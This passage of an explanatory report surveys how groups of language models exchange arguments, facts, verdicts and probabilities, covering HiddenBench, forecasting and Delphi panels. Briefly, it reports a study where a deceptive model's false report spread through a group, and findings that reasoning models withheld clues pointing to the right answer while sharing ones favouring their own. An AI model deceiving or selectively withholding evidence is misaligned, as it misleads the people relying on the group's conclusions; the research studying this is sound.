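The judge scored 0.684 when it saw answers and rationales, 0.654 with answers alone and 0.655 with rationales alone. The score fell to 0.482 when the researchers moved each rationale to a different candidate, so the rationales did influence its judgments. Yet rationales alone were no more useful than answers alone. A judge that sees the question and eight answers can work on the problem itself and favour the answer it reaches, so it may not need anyone else's argument.

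Hiding the answers from a judge of this kind did not help and may have slightly reduced accuracy. The evidence is limited to one judge model and sets that Ji and colleagues selected for diagnosis, and the difference between seeing both parts and seeing one was only 0.03. The judge also had no earlier answer of its own to defend or abandon, so the test doesn't show how a peer would respond. The value of the judge's ranking also depends on the rule that turns it into a final answer, which Ji and colleagues tested separately.

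### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or no longer current. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the three models that Batra and colleagues studied have roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. None of the studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

The percentages should not be assumed to hold for other models. When Hao and colleagues repeated their main experiment, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o, so there was much less for a debate to settle. On those 141 questions, the copies changed their answers 11.9% of the time when they reconsidered alone. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers 74.1% of the time when reconsidering alone, but only 47.8% of the time when it saw its peers' verdicts.

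With bare verdicts, GPT-4o made slightly more corrections than new errors, but DeepSeek and Qwen3-Plus showed almost no such surplus. DeepSeek copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone made 40 beneficial and 39 harmful switches, and the equivalent Qwen3-Plus copies made 39 and 37.

The finding that arguments sway models more than verdicts do seems more likely to hold for other models than the exact rates at which models change their answers. In Hao and colleagues' tests, a specific argument swayed every model more than a bare verdict did, including the two newer models, and Batra and colleagues found a similar pattern in three unrelated small models. A designer can reasonably expect the same in a new system, but has much less reason to expect that the influence of arguments will make the group more accurate, because the same models also followed mistaken arguments.

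Newer models may change their verdicts less often. In the two-model versions of Qian's debates on opinion questions, the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B dropped from complete to partial agreement with its own earlier statement in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability it gave its chosen option hardly changed. Arguments could thus weaken its support for its own reasoning without changing its verdict. But opinion questions have no right answer that an argument could prove, so these models might still change their verdicts when shown a sound proof or a convincing false one.

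## Passing on facts instead of arguments

Arguments influence models more than verdicts do, but they can spread a mistake in the writer's reasoning. To avoid this, a model can forward only the facts it has and let each reader draw its own conclusion. In the chest-pain case, C would send only the lines from the nurse's note.

Passing on facts can add information only if the recipients don't already have them. A and B would learn nothing new from a second copy of the admission summary, though repeating a line might draw their attention to something they overlooked. The best evidence therefore comes from hidden-profile tasks, in which each model has facts the others lack.

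### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Li, Naito and Shirado introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time when given every fact, but at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and one member's private fact.

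In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or follow a driveway or walking trails up to North Hill.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. |
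| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Leader 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. But Leader 1 could reasonably take the river level as a sign that the bridge is still safe, and so argue sincerely but wrongly for West City. If Leader 1 shared the river level instead, anyone who knew about the dam could see the danger.

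Li, Naito and Shirado compared groups of four GPT-4.1 copies with groups of four people on this task and two others. The people chatted online for 15 minutes and earned a dollar or two for correct answers.

| Share choosing the right option | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had every fact, but discussion closed only about a third of the gap between its results in the first and last columns, compared with just over half for people. Three tasks are too few for a firm comparison. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar difference on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member had initially picked a card, groups of people nearly always brought it up early, while groups of models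 often never mentioned it.

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single models given every fact. Most of these models are no longer current, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 95.4% when given every fact, but 43.1% when its copies held different facts and spoke in turn.

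### Getting models to share what they know

A group can fail because its messages cannot carry the information it needs, or because its members don't send and use that information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) draws this distinction while comparing three ways to communicate: sending probabilities, sending facts, and asking a question first. On HiddenBench the models could state their facts, so the failure came from what they put in their messages.

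Li, Naito and Shirado confirmed this on 18 of the tasks by attaching everything each model knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the models could combine the facts once they had them.

Asking models to share information is less reliable. On the three tasks above, telling them to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 23.3% to 46.7%. A more specific request worked better. Li, Naito and Shirado held two rounds of discussion before the vote, and in each round every model gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading answer might be wrong. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks.

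Babu and colleagues had a separate program direct the discussion. At each turn it could ask a model for a fact nobody had mentioned, invite the quietest model to speak, ask a dissenter to explain, or challenge the leading answer. When the program chose among these by fixed rules, accuracy averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when models spoke in turn. Removing the invitation to the quietest model lowered accuracy the most, which is consistent with missing facts being the main problem. But these discussions also included arguments, so the results do not isolate the effect of sharing facts.

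### Facts and debate at equal cost

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* more directly compares passing on facts with arguing. Lixuan He and colleagues gave four copies of Qwen3.8-27B different private facts from each HiddenBench task. In some runs the copies debated in the usual way, and in others each could forward only its own facts, copied word for word.

An exchange costs more than a single answer, so He and colleagues held the budget equal. They divided the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a group wrote by the average number that one copy writes when it answers alone. By this measure a two-round debate cost as much as 8.8 independent answers. They then compared the group with a vote among that many independent answers, and with the chance that at least one of them is right. For a question that a copy answers correctly with probability *p*, that chance among *n* independent answers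 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A vote or judge that picks one of the independent answers can be right only when at least one of those answers is right. A group that is right more often than that must have reached some right answers through its exchange.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Cost in independent answers | Chance that at least one of them is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
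| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Shared facts with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Forwarded facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |
| One model with every fact, same budget | 94.2% | | |

Forwarding facts took less compute than debate and was more accurate. A two-round debate still reached only about 78% accuracy when models were given a hint that others held different facts, so knowing this alone does not explain the advantage. He et al. think debate does worse because its messages contain conclusions drawn from partial facts, which the models receiving them adopt in place of the facts they lack. The advantage was larger with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, where forwarding beat a two-round debate with the hint by 55 percentage points.

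The last column is easy to beat on these tasks, because each independent copy has only one member's facts. If a copy is right 10% of the time, six attempts include a right answer only 47% of the time. If every copy had all the facts and were right 80% of the time, six independent attempts would almost always include a right answer. The single model with every fact is therefore a harder comparison, and forwarding beat it by 1.7 points, or about one task in 65.

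Babu and colleagues report a larger advantage over full information. Their best controllers matched or beat fully informed models on 11 of 12 models tested. But the fully informed models answered without any discussion, so they had less opportunity to reason. The comparison by He and colleagues is fairer, and it suggests that forwarding mostly recovers the performance of one well-informed model. A designer who can put every fact in one prompt should usually do that instead of forwarding.

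Forwarding is more useful when no model can read everything. He and colleagues also built 128 questions whose answers were spread over more documents than one copy of the model was allowed to open. When three copies divided the reading and a fourth combined their summaries, the group scored 93.0%. When copies worked independently at the same cost, at least one of them answered correctly only 17.1% of the time. The researchers selected questions that a single copy usually failed, so the difference will be smaller on ordinary questions.

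### An argument that misled a fully informed model

A bad argument can mislead a model even when it has all the evidence. Sharing facts with comments gave every copy the same facts as forwarding did, but also let the copies add remarks. In one run, an argument in these remarks misled even a copy that held all the facts. When the copies forwarded only facts on the same task, all four found the answer.

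One run cannot show how often this happens, so the gap of 7.8 percentage points between the two procedures is better evidence that comments can do harm. But when He and colleagues had copies both comment and forward their facts, accuracy was 97.2%, slightly higher than with forwarding alone. Comments may be harmless if readers also receive the facts in separate messages. It therefore seems more important for designers to make sure the facts arrive than to ban every argument.

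### When every model reads the same question

Exchange helped much less when the models started with the same information. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four copies of Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.9% after a two-round debate. This was not reliably better than one copy answering alone, although the debate used as much compute as 4.2 answers.

He and colleagues also tested copies of Qwen3.5-9B on six sets of tasks in which every copy saw the whole question. Debate never reliably beat a vote that used the same amount of compute. On GPQA-Diamond, debate scored between 0.5 points below the vote and 2.2 points above it, differences that could be due to chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, where models search a fixed collection of documents, debates among eight or sixteen copies scored 16 to 18 points below the vote.

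He and colleagues suggest this is because a message mostly repeats information its reader already has. This could also explain why the evidence board that Ji and colleagues tested did not clearly beat a vote, since it pooled evidence from copies that had all read the same question.

### Withheld dissent and selective sharing

A model that has a decisive fact may still go along with the group. Mansuri and colleagues' formula, introduced earlier, predicts that discussion cannot correct a group that starts out wrong if its members hide their disagreement too often. They tested this prediction by giving nine models a hidden-profile task in which each message contained a recommended answer and at most one private clue, with no free-form argument.

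Some groups received instructions to answer honestly, others to value cohesion, and the rest received neither. Groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden dissent exceeded the formula's limit. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

When the researchers made models always state their own answers, accuracy rose only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public as in private, so misreporting their answers was not what limited their accuracy. The formula underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. The extra recoveries came when hidden clues reached the rest of the group, an effect the formula leaves out because it tracks only whether answers are right.

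Mansuri and colleagues also measured how often a group had shared enough evidence to determine the answer, and how often it answered correctly once it had. The group's accuracy is roughly the product of these two rates. If a group shares enough evidence 50% of the time and answers correctly in 80% of those cases, it will be right about 40% of the time.

GPT-4o mini shared enough evidence more often than the models that reason before answering, but used it less well. The reasoning models tended to share clues that supported their own answers and withhold clues that pointed to the right one. A stronger model may be better at interpreting facts but worse at choosing which ones to send. Requiring models to send only facts would not solve this problem if each model still chose which facts to send.

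### Dividing the evidence on purpose

If models gain more from an exchange when they hold different facts, a designer might deliberately divide the evidence among them. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents.

Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all received the most relevant half of the documents. The software divided the other half among them, so each copy also had some documents the others lacked. Each copy made a forecast, read the other copies' forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers then combined the final forecasts, giving more weight to those closer to 0% or 100%.

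The argument for dividing the documents is that it makes errors less alike. Suppose a share ρ of the evidence is public, and each forecaster's error is ρ times an error from the public evidence plus (1 − ρ) times an error from the private evidence. If these errors are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

When all the evidence is public, the correlation is 1 and three forecasters are worth only one independent forecaster. When half is public, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the three are worth 1.5. The formula does not account for the accuracy that each forecaster may lose by reading less.

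The table gives the results as Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Evidence | What the copies exchanged | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Forecasts and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
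| All shared | Forecasts and reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Divided | Nothing | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Divided | Forecasts only | 0.211 | 70.4% |

The benefit of dividing the evidence is less certain than the first two rows suggest. Li, Tao and colleagues ran the divided version three times, and its Brier score averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is too close to 0.193 to show that dividing the documents helped. Removing the reasons seems to have hurt the forecasts by a larger margin. Without them, a copy could see that another forecast differed but not what evidence lay behind it.

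The copies sent reasons based on their documents rather than the documents themselves, so the study doesn't show whether forwarding the documents would work better. If all the evidence would fit in every prompt, the results give little reason to divide it.

### Choosing and checking the facts

HiddenBench makes forwarding easy because each private fact is a short, separate sentence. Ordinary records mix observations with interpretations. Even the "clear chest X-ray" in the admission summary is a conclusion that somebody drew from an image. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-5 prepares such material by breaking the background to an issue into short, checkable statements and separating those critical to the decision from general context. But a model that does this has to interpret the text, and may drop a detail whose importance depends on a fact held elsewhere, like the river level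 in the evacuation task.

Somebody must also choose what to send, because software can forward four sentences in full but not hundreds of pages. If C chooses, it may favour its own diagnosis. The designer can reduce this risk by forwarding everything the readers lack, when there is room, or by letting the readers ask for what they need. HiddenBench may make selection look easier than it is, since each of its private facts usually helps rule out an option. In Mansuri and colleagues' medical cases, most private clues were neutral, and even the crucial one was weak compared with the shared description of the patient.

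A report copied word for word can still be false. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest groups of models could reconstruct facts from scattered evidence, but were much less successful when one deceptive model held a key piece. Other models sometimes kept repeating its false report after the deceptive model had left. The paper recommends recording where each fact came from and distinguishing first-hand evidence from repetition. In the chest-pain case, C should keep the label "Nurse's note" so that a later message from A about the calf does not look like a second examination.

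In some problems, no model has facts that the others lack. Models trying to prove the same theorem, for example, all have its statement and can search the same library of known results, so they differ only in which steps of an argument they have found. He et al. gave copies of Qwen3.5-9B 100 algebra theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Groups that debated solved about five percentage points fewer than independent copies at the same cost, though the difference could be due to chance. A model could still forward an intermediate result that the checker has accepted, because its peers can use that result even if the model that found it is unreliable.

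## Sharing probabilities and confidence

A model that can't share everything it knows can still send a probability with its verdict. "Pulmonary embolism, 80%" is barely longer than the verdict alone, but other models can give it more weight than a 51% guess. Software can combine these probabilities by formula, and sending them without arguments avoids spreading reasoning that is persuasive but mistaken. Under ideal conditions, a group that exchanges only probabilities can reach the same answer as if it had shared all its evidence. Language models are far from meeting those conditions. Their stated confidence is often too high, and a probability doesn't show what evidence it is based on.

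### What two matching numbers can mean

Suppose A and B both start from a 20% chance that the patient has a pulmonary embolism. Each then finds evidence that is four times as likely if she has one as if she doesn't. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The evidence multiplies these odds by four, to 1, so each model reports 50%.

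Averaging the two reports gives 50%, which is right if both models are relying on the same swollen calf, because only one multiplication then applies. If A's evidence is the long flight and B's is the swollen calf, and these are independent given the diagnosis, both multiplications apply. The odds are then 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, so the right answer is 80%.

For independent evidence, the general rule is

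combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / starting odds

where the division avoids counting the starting odds twice. Since both models report 50% in either case, no formula that uses only their numbers and the starting odds can be right in both. A few words of explanation from each model would settle it.

Real evidence usually overlaps in part. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had 30 pairs of open models exchange their reasoning once, then combined each pair's confidence. Their formula starts from even odds. When two models agree, it adds the logarithms of their odds, as if their evidence were independent, and multiplies the sum by a discount fitted on questions with known answers. Without the discount, two models that agree and are each 80% sure would have a combined confidence of 94%.

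The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would lower that 94% to 86%. A discount of 0.5 would make two equally confident models that agree no more confident together than one alone, so at the median the second model seems to have added fairly little. The discount nearly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy. But it is fitted to a whole set of questions, so it can't show whether A and B are relying on the same calf.

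### Why agreement need not mean pooled evidence

The theoretical case for exchanging probabilities goes back to Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considered two people with a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

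John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two people could come to agree on a probability in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). The two take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on the other's latest announcement. If each could have observed only finitely many things, they reach the same probability after finitely many announcements.

For example, a computer picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and the question is whether the number is either 3 or 4. A learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. B learns the same for the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped. The number is 1.

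1. A knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and announces 1/3.
2. B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and announces 1/2.
3. A can infer that the number is at most 4 but already knew that, and announces 1/3 again.
4. If the number had been 4, A would now be certain of it. B can therefore rule out 4, and also announces 1/3.

B learned from hearing A give the same number twice. If A had shared verdicts instead, it would have answered "no" both times, and B would have had less information.

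However, the shared probability may not be the one that the pooled evidence supports. Suppose A sees how one fair coin landed, B sees how another landed, and the question is whether the coins match. Each announces 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although together they have enough information to answer with certainty. One message from each reporting what its coin showed would have been enough.

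The theorems also assume perfect reasoners who each know what evidence the other could have seen. Language models do not reliably update this way. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, for example, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between Aumann's ideal reasoners, who can themselves agree without using the best evidence.

### When calibrated probabilities beat verdicts

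A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) constructed a puzzle in which exchanging calibrated probabilities works but exchanging verdicts fails. In the puzzle's three-coin version, the chance that the right answer is "yes" starts at 50%.

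- The first coin moves it by 20 points, up for heads and down for tails.
- The second coin moves it by 15 points, in the same direction as the first move for heads and the opposite direction for tails.
- The third coin moves it by 10 points, in the same direction as the second move for heads and the opposite direction for tails.

A sees the first and third coins, and B sees the second. The coins land heads, tails, heads.

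| Turn | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Yes |
| B | 55% | Yes |
| A | 45% | Yes |

A can't use the third coin at first, because its effect depends on the second. When B lowers the probability to 55%, A can tell that the second coin landed tails and that the third coin also lowers the probability. The true chance is 45%, so the better answer is "no". If they exchanged only verdicts, B would answer "yes" whichever way the second coin landed, since the chance would be either 85% or 55%. A would learn nothing and repeat its first answer. With these numbers, exchanging verdicts ends on the worse answer a quarter of the time.

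The method depends on A interpreting B's number correctly. If B leans towards A's view and reports 75% instead of 55%, A will probably read this as a rough 85%, conclude that the second coin landed heads, and announce 95%. Shi and colleagues proved that software can correct a consistent bias of this kind by learning from past exchanges how often "yes" was right after each combination of messages. The correction fails if B sends the same number for different beliefs.

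In a test of the idea, two models each saw half the squares of a six-by-six maze and had to agree on every move. Small networks trained for the task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. Adding overconfidence and a pull towards the previous message made performance fall from round to round. Recalibrating each message in light of the one before it recovered nearly all of the loss.

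Existing language models did less well. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved about as many mazes, or fewer, when they wrote out their own probabilities as when they sent only moves. GPT-4.1-mini solved slightly more. When software recalibrated the probabilities using 100 other mazes, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes as with their raw probabilities.

Part of this improvement had little to do with communicating uncertainty. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, because the mazes ran from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as recalibration. For GPT-5, recalibration did slightly better after several rounds.

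When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, including their reasoning, success fell almost to zero. This is the strongest result in favor of sharing numbers rather than reasons, but the comparison was uneven. The numbers were recalibrated using the answers to 100 similar mazes, while the full responses had no comparable adjustment. A long description of half a maze may also be unusually hard to use. The result is a good reason to test short messages, but it does not show that sharing probabilities would work better than sharing arguments about a diagnosis.

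### Following whoever is surer

People sometimes gain a lot from comparing confidence. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and when the two disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone, even when they weren't told which answers were right. Pairs who could not talk had no such advantage.

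Trouche and colleagues found that arguments mattered more than confidence on logic puzzles. When people judge a brief flash, however, they have hardly anything to argue about, and almost the only useful thing they can share is how clearly each of them saw it.

Confidence can also mislead a pair, even when both members report it honestly. Bahrami and colleagues explained their results with a model in which each person conveys their confidence accurately and the pair adopts the surer person's answer. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each person detects differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

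(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together, but a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. In the experiments, badly matched pairs also did worse than their better member. Mixing strong and weak AI models is likely to cause a similar problem, especially if the weak models express as much confidence as the strong ones.

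### Showing confidence in a debate

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) added a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each message in debates between GPT-4o mini and a second model. The table shows the results when the models reported their own scores and software corrected them using separate questions. BIGGSM and MATH test mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

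| Test | With Llama 3.1 70B, no confidence | With Llama 3.1 70B, confidence shown | With Phi-4, no confidence | With Phi-4, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM | 62.1% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.0% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| MMLU | 78.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| MATH | 69.3% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

These gains of about three to five points combine two effects. When the models still disagreed at the end, the version with confidence took the more confident model's answer, while the version without it chose at random. That better tie-break would have raised accuracy even if seeing each other's scores had no effect on the models' answers. But it can't explain the whole gain, because each model's own final answers also improved in all 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 6.4 points. Showing corrected confidence therefore seems to have helped the models revise their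 answers.

Wu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from showing models each other's uncorrected confidence scores. Their models debated puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Seeing the scores raised the share of roles the group identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. That could be chance, but it is also compatible with a gain as large as Lin and Hooi's. Showing confidence had no clear effect on agreement either, so the results on these puzzles give little support to the worry that it makes groups converge too soon.

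Models can also learn to report and use confidence. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models with a reward that includes the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome (its answer being right or wrong). A model that reports 90% confidence loses about 0.1 (−ln 0.9) if it is right and about 2.3 (−ln 0.1) if it is wrong. On average, a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Another part of the reward is for answering correctly after reading the peers' answers and confidence scores, which encourages the models to use those scores.

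Their mathematical argument starts from a model of debate in which each member counts the answers it reads. If 60% of its peers' answers are right, 60% of the new counts go to the right answer, so debate leaves the average belief in that answer unchanged. If members instead weight answers by confidence, and right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones, the right answer gets 1.2 of every 1.6 units of weight, or 75%, so belief in it tends to rise.

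The proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right. If the opposite were true, the same arithmetic would spread errors.

To isolate the effect of confidence, Zhu and colleagues also trained models to choose among answers without it. When both versions started from equally varied first answers, the version with confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight partly overlapping test sets. The typical difference was about one percentage point. Confidence seems to help once a model has learned to report it accurately, but it does not replace a stronger model.

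### How discussion changes confidence

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that it is risky to use final confidence to decide when to stop a debate or which answer to trust. They compared discussions that ended in right and wrong answers across several kinds of task. The discussions were between open models that read one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores out of 100.

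| Outcome | Rise in confidence from first round to last | Confidence in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.54 | 93.10 |
| Wrong answer | 10.49 | 89.34 |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in the wrong discussions as in the right ones. If both columns describe the same discussions, the right ones started at about 88 and the wrong ones at about 79, so the right ones had less room to rise. As a share of the distance to 100, the rises were similar, at about 45% for the right discussions and 50% for the wrong ones.

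The bigger problem is that the confidence gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about nine points to four. The models' first-round confidence was a better predictor of which discussions would end well than their confidence afterward. This is a good reason to store the first scores separately. It doesn't show that hiding scores would have prevented the rise in confidence, because the models always saw one another's scores, answers and explanations.

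Seeing a peer's number can also affect a model in ways unrelated to the number's value as evidence, as earlier scores affected GPT-4.1 when it graded text. The safest order is to collect each model's own probability first, correct it using questions with known answers, and then decide whether showing it to other models improves the result.

### Forecasts

Forecasting suits the exchange of probabilities because forecasting questions call for them and nobody can prove the answer in advance. In an early study without discussion between models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) combined the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. They also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast. Both models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human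 and machine forecasts did better still, so the models had given the human median the wrong weight.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested what happens when models read one another's forecasts and reasons. Groups of three models answered 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. In some runs each model received different background information, and in others all three received the same.

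The score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before reading peers | After reading peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Mixed models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 |
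| Copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first row's change was statistically significant (p = 0.017). It is an improvement of about 4%, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust the p-value for their four main comparisons, so the result needs repeating. But it fits the idea that copies of a model gain little from one another because they tend to make the same mistakes.

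The study can't show whether pooling information helps, because the models had little useful information to pool. Their background information came from summaries of comments by Metaculus users, and it did not make even their first forecasts significantly more accurate.

The models also saw numbers and reasons together. Li, Tao and colleagues had compared exchanging forecasts with and without reasons, and leaving out the reasons gave worse results. Neither experiment tested reasons without the numbers, the comparison a designer would need before hiding forecasts from peers.

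### Delphi panels made of models

Some researchers have replaced the experts in a Delphi study with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a panel of models in this way for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. The panel assigns a probability to each basic claim, and multiplying these gives the confidence in the conclusion. In a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 97% each, the whole would reach only 81%. Errors of a few percentage points, which would hardly matter in an ordinary forecast, can therefore decide whether the conclusion reaches 95%.

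In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used panels of five copies of a model, each with a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Another model, acting as facilitator, summarized the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values.

The method's most impressive results come from a test in which each panel answered only once, without any exchange. Panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and were off by about five percentage points on average. These results support asking models for estimates, but they don't show whether feedback helps.

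Feedback did bring the members of each panel closer together. On questions from a study of ransomware risk, copies of the same model with different roles differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. So five panellists could agree to within half a point while a panel built on another model gave a clearly different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, instead of the final spread within a panel.

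One question in the ransomware study also shows why the reasons are worth keeping. The question was how much money an attack would bring in, and the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts had estimated the size of a payment when one is made. Four of the five panellists in each model panel instead started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. Their rationales showed that their estimates were low because they had read the question differently, although the estimates alone looked like a disagreement about risk. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

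## Writing messages that withhold the verdict

The experiments described so far do not show that hiding verdicts makes a group more accurate when all the models have read the same question. A designer may still hide them, for instance because the models keep settling on a popular wrong answer. Ji and colleagues' models did this less often with an evidence board than with an open committee. Messages that hide the verdict must give reasons without the answer, which is difficult because most arguments reveal the conclusion they support.

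### Removing the verdict in three steps

In the chest-pain case, suppose that C, which has read the nurse's note, writes this response:

> The chest X-ray is clear, which makes pneumonia unlikely. She took a long flight three days ago, and her left calf is swollen. A clot in the leg can break off and lodge in the lung, which would explain the sudden pain. Pulmonary embolism fits best, so she needs a scan today. Final answer: pulmonary embolism.

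The table shows what A and B would read after each step.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| 1. Delete the final answer line | "The chest X-ray is clear, which makes pneumonia unlikely. She took a long flight three days ago, and her left calf is swollen. A clot in the leg can break off and lodge in the lung, which would explain the sudden pain. Pulmonary embolism fits best, so she needs a scan today." |
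| 2. Delete whatever else states or implies the conclusion | "The chest X-ray is clear. She took a long flight three days ago, and her left calf is swollen. A clot in the leg can break off and lodge in the lung." |
| 3. Turn the rest into separate claims that bear on several options | "Clear X-ray: compatible with pulmonary embolism and pericarditis, less usual in pneumonia. Long flight: raises the risk of a clot in the leg, and of catching a respiratory infection. Swollen left calf: can come from a clot or a muscle injury." |

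The first step has little downside if the software has already stored the verdict, and it can remove a mistake. *When Identity Skews Debate* includes a debate about a baby with persistent diarrhoea. The right answer was a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests lactose. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B argued mainly that lactose was the problem, but chose fructose intolerance in its last line. A second copy worked out the right answer again, then cited its peer's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. Without the last line, the peer's message would mostly have supported the right answer.

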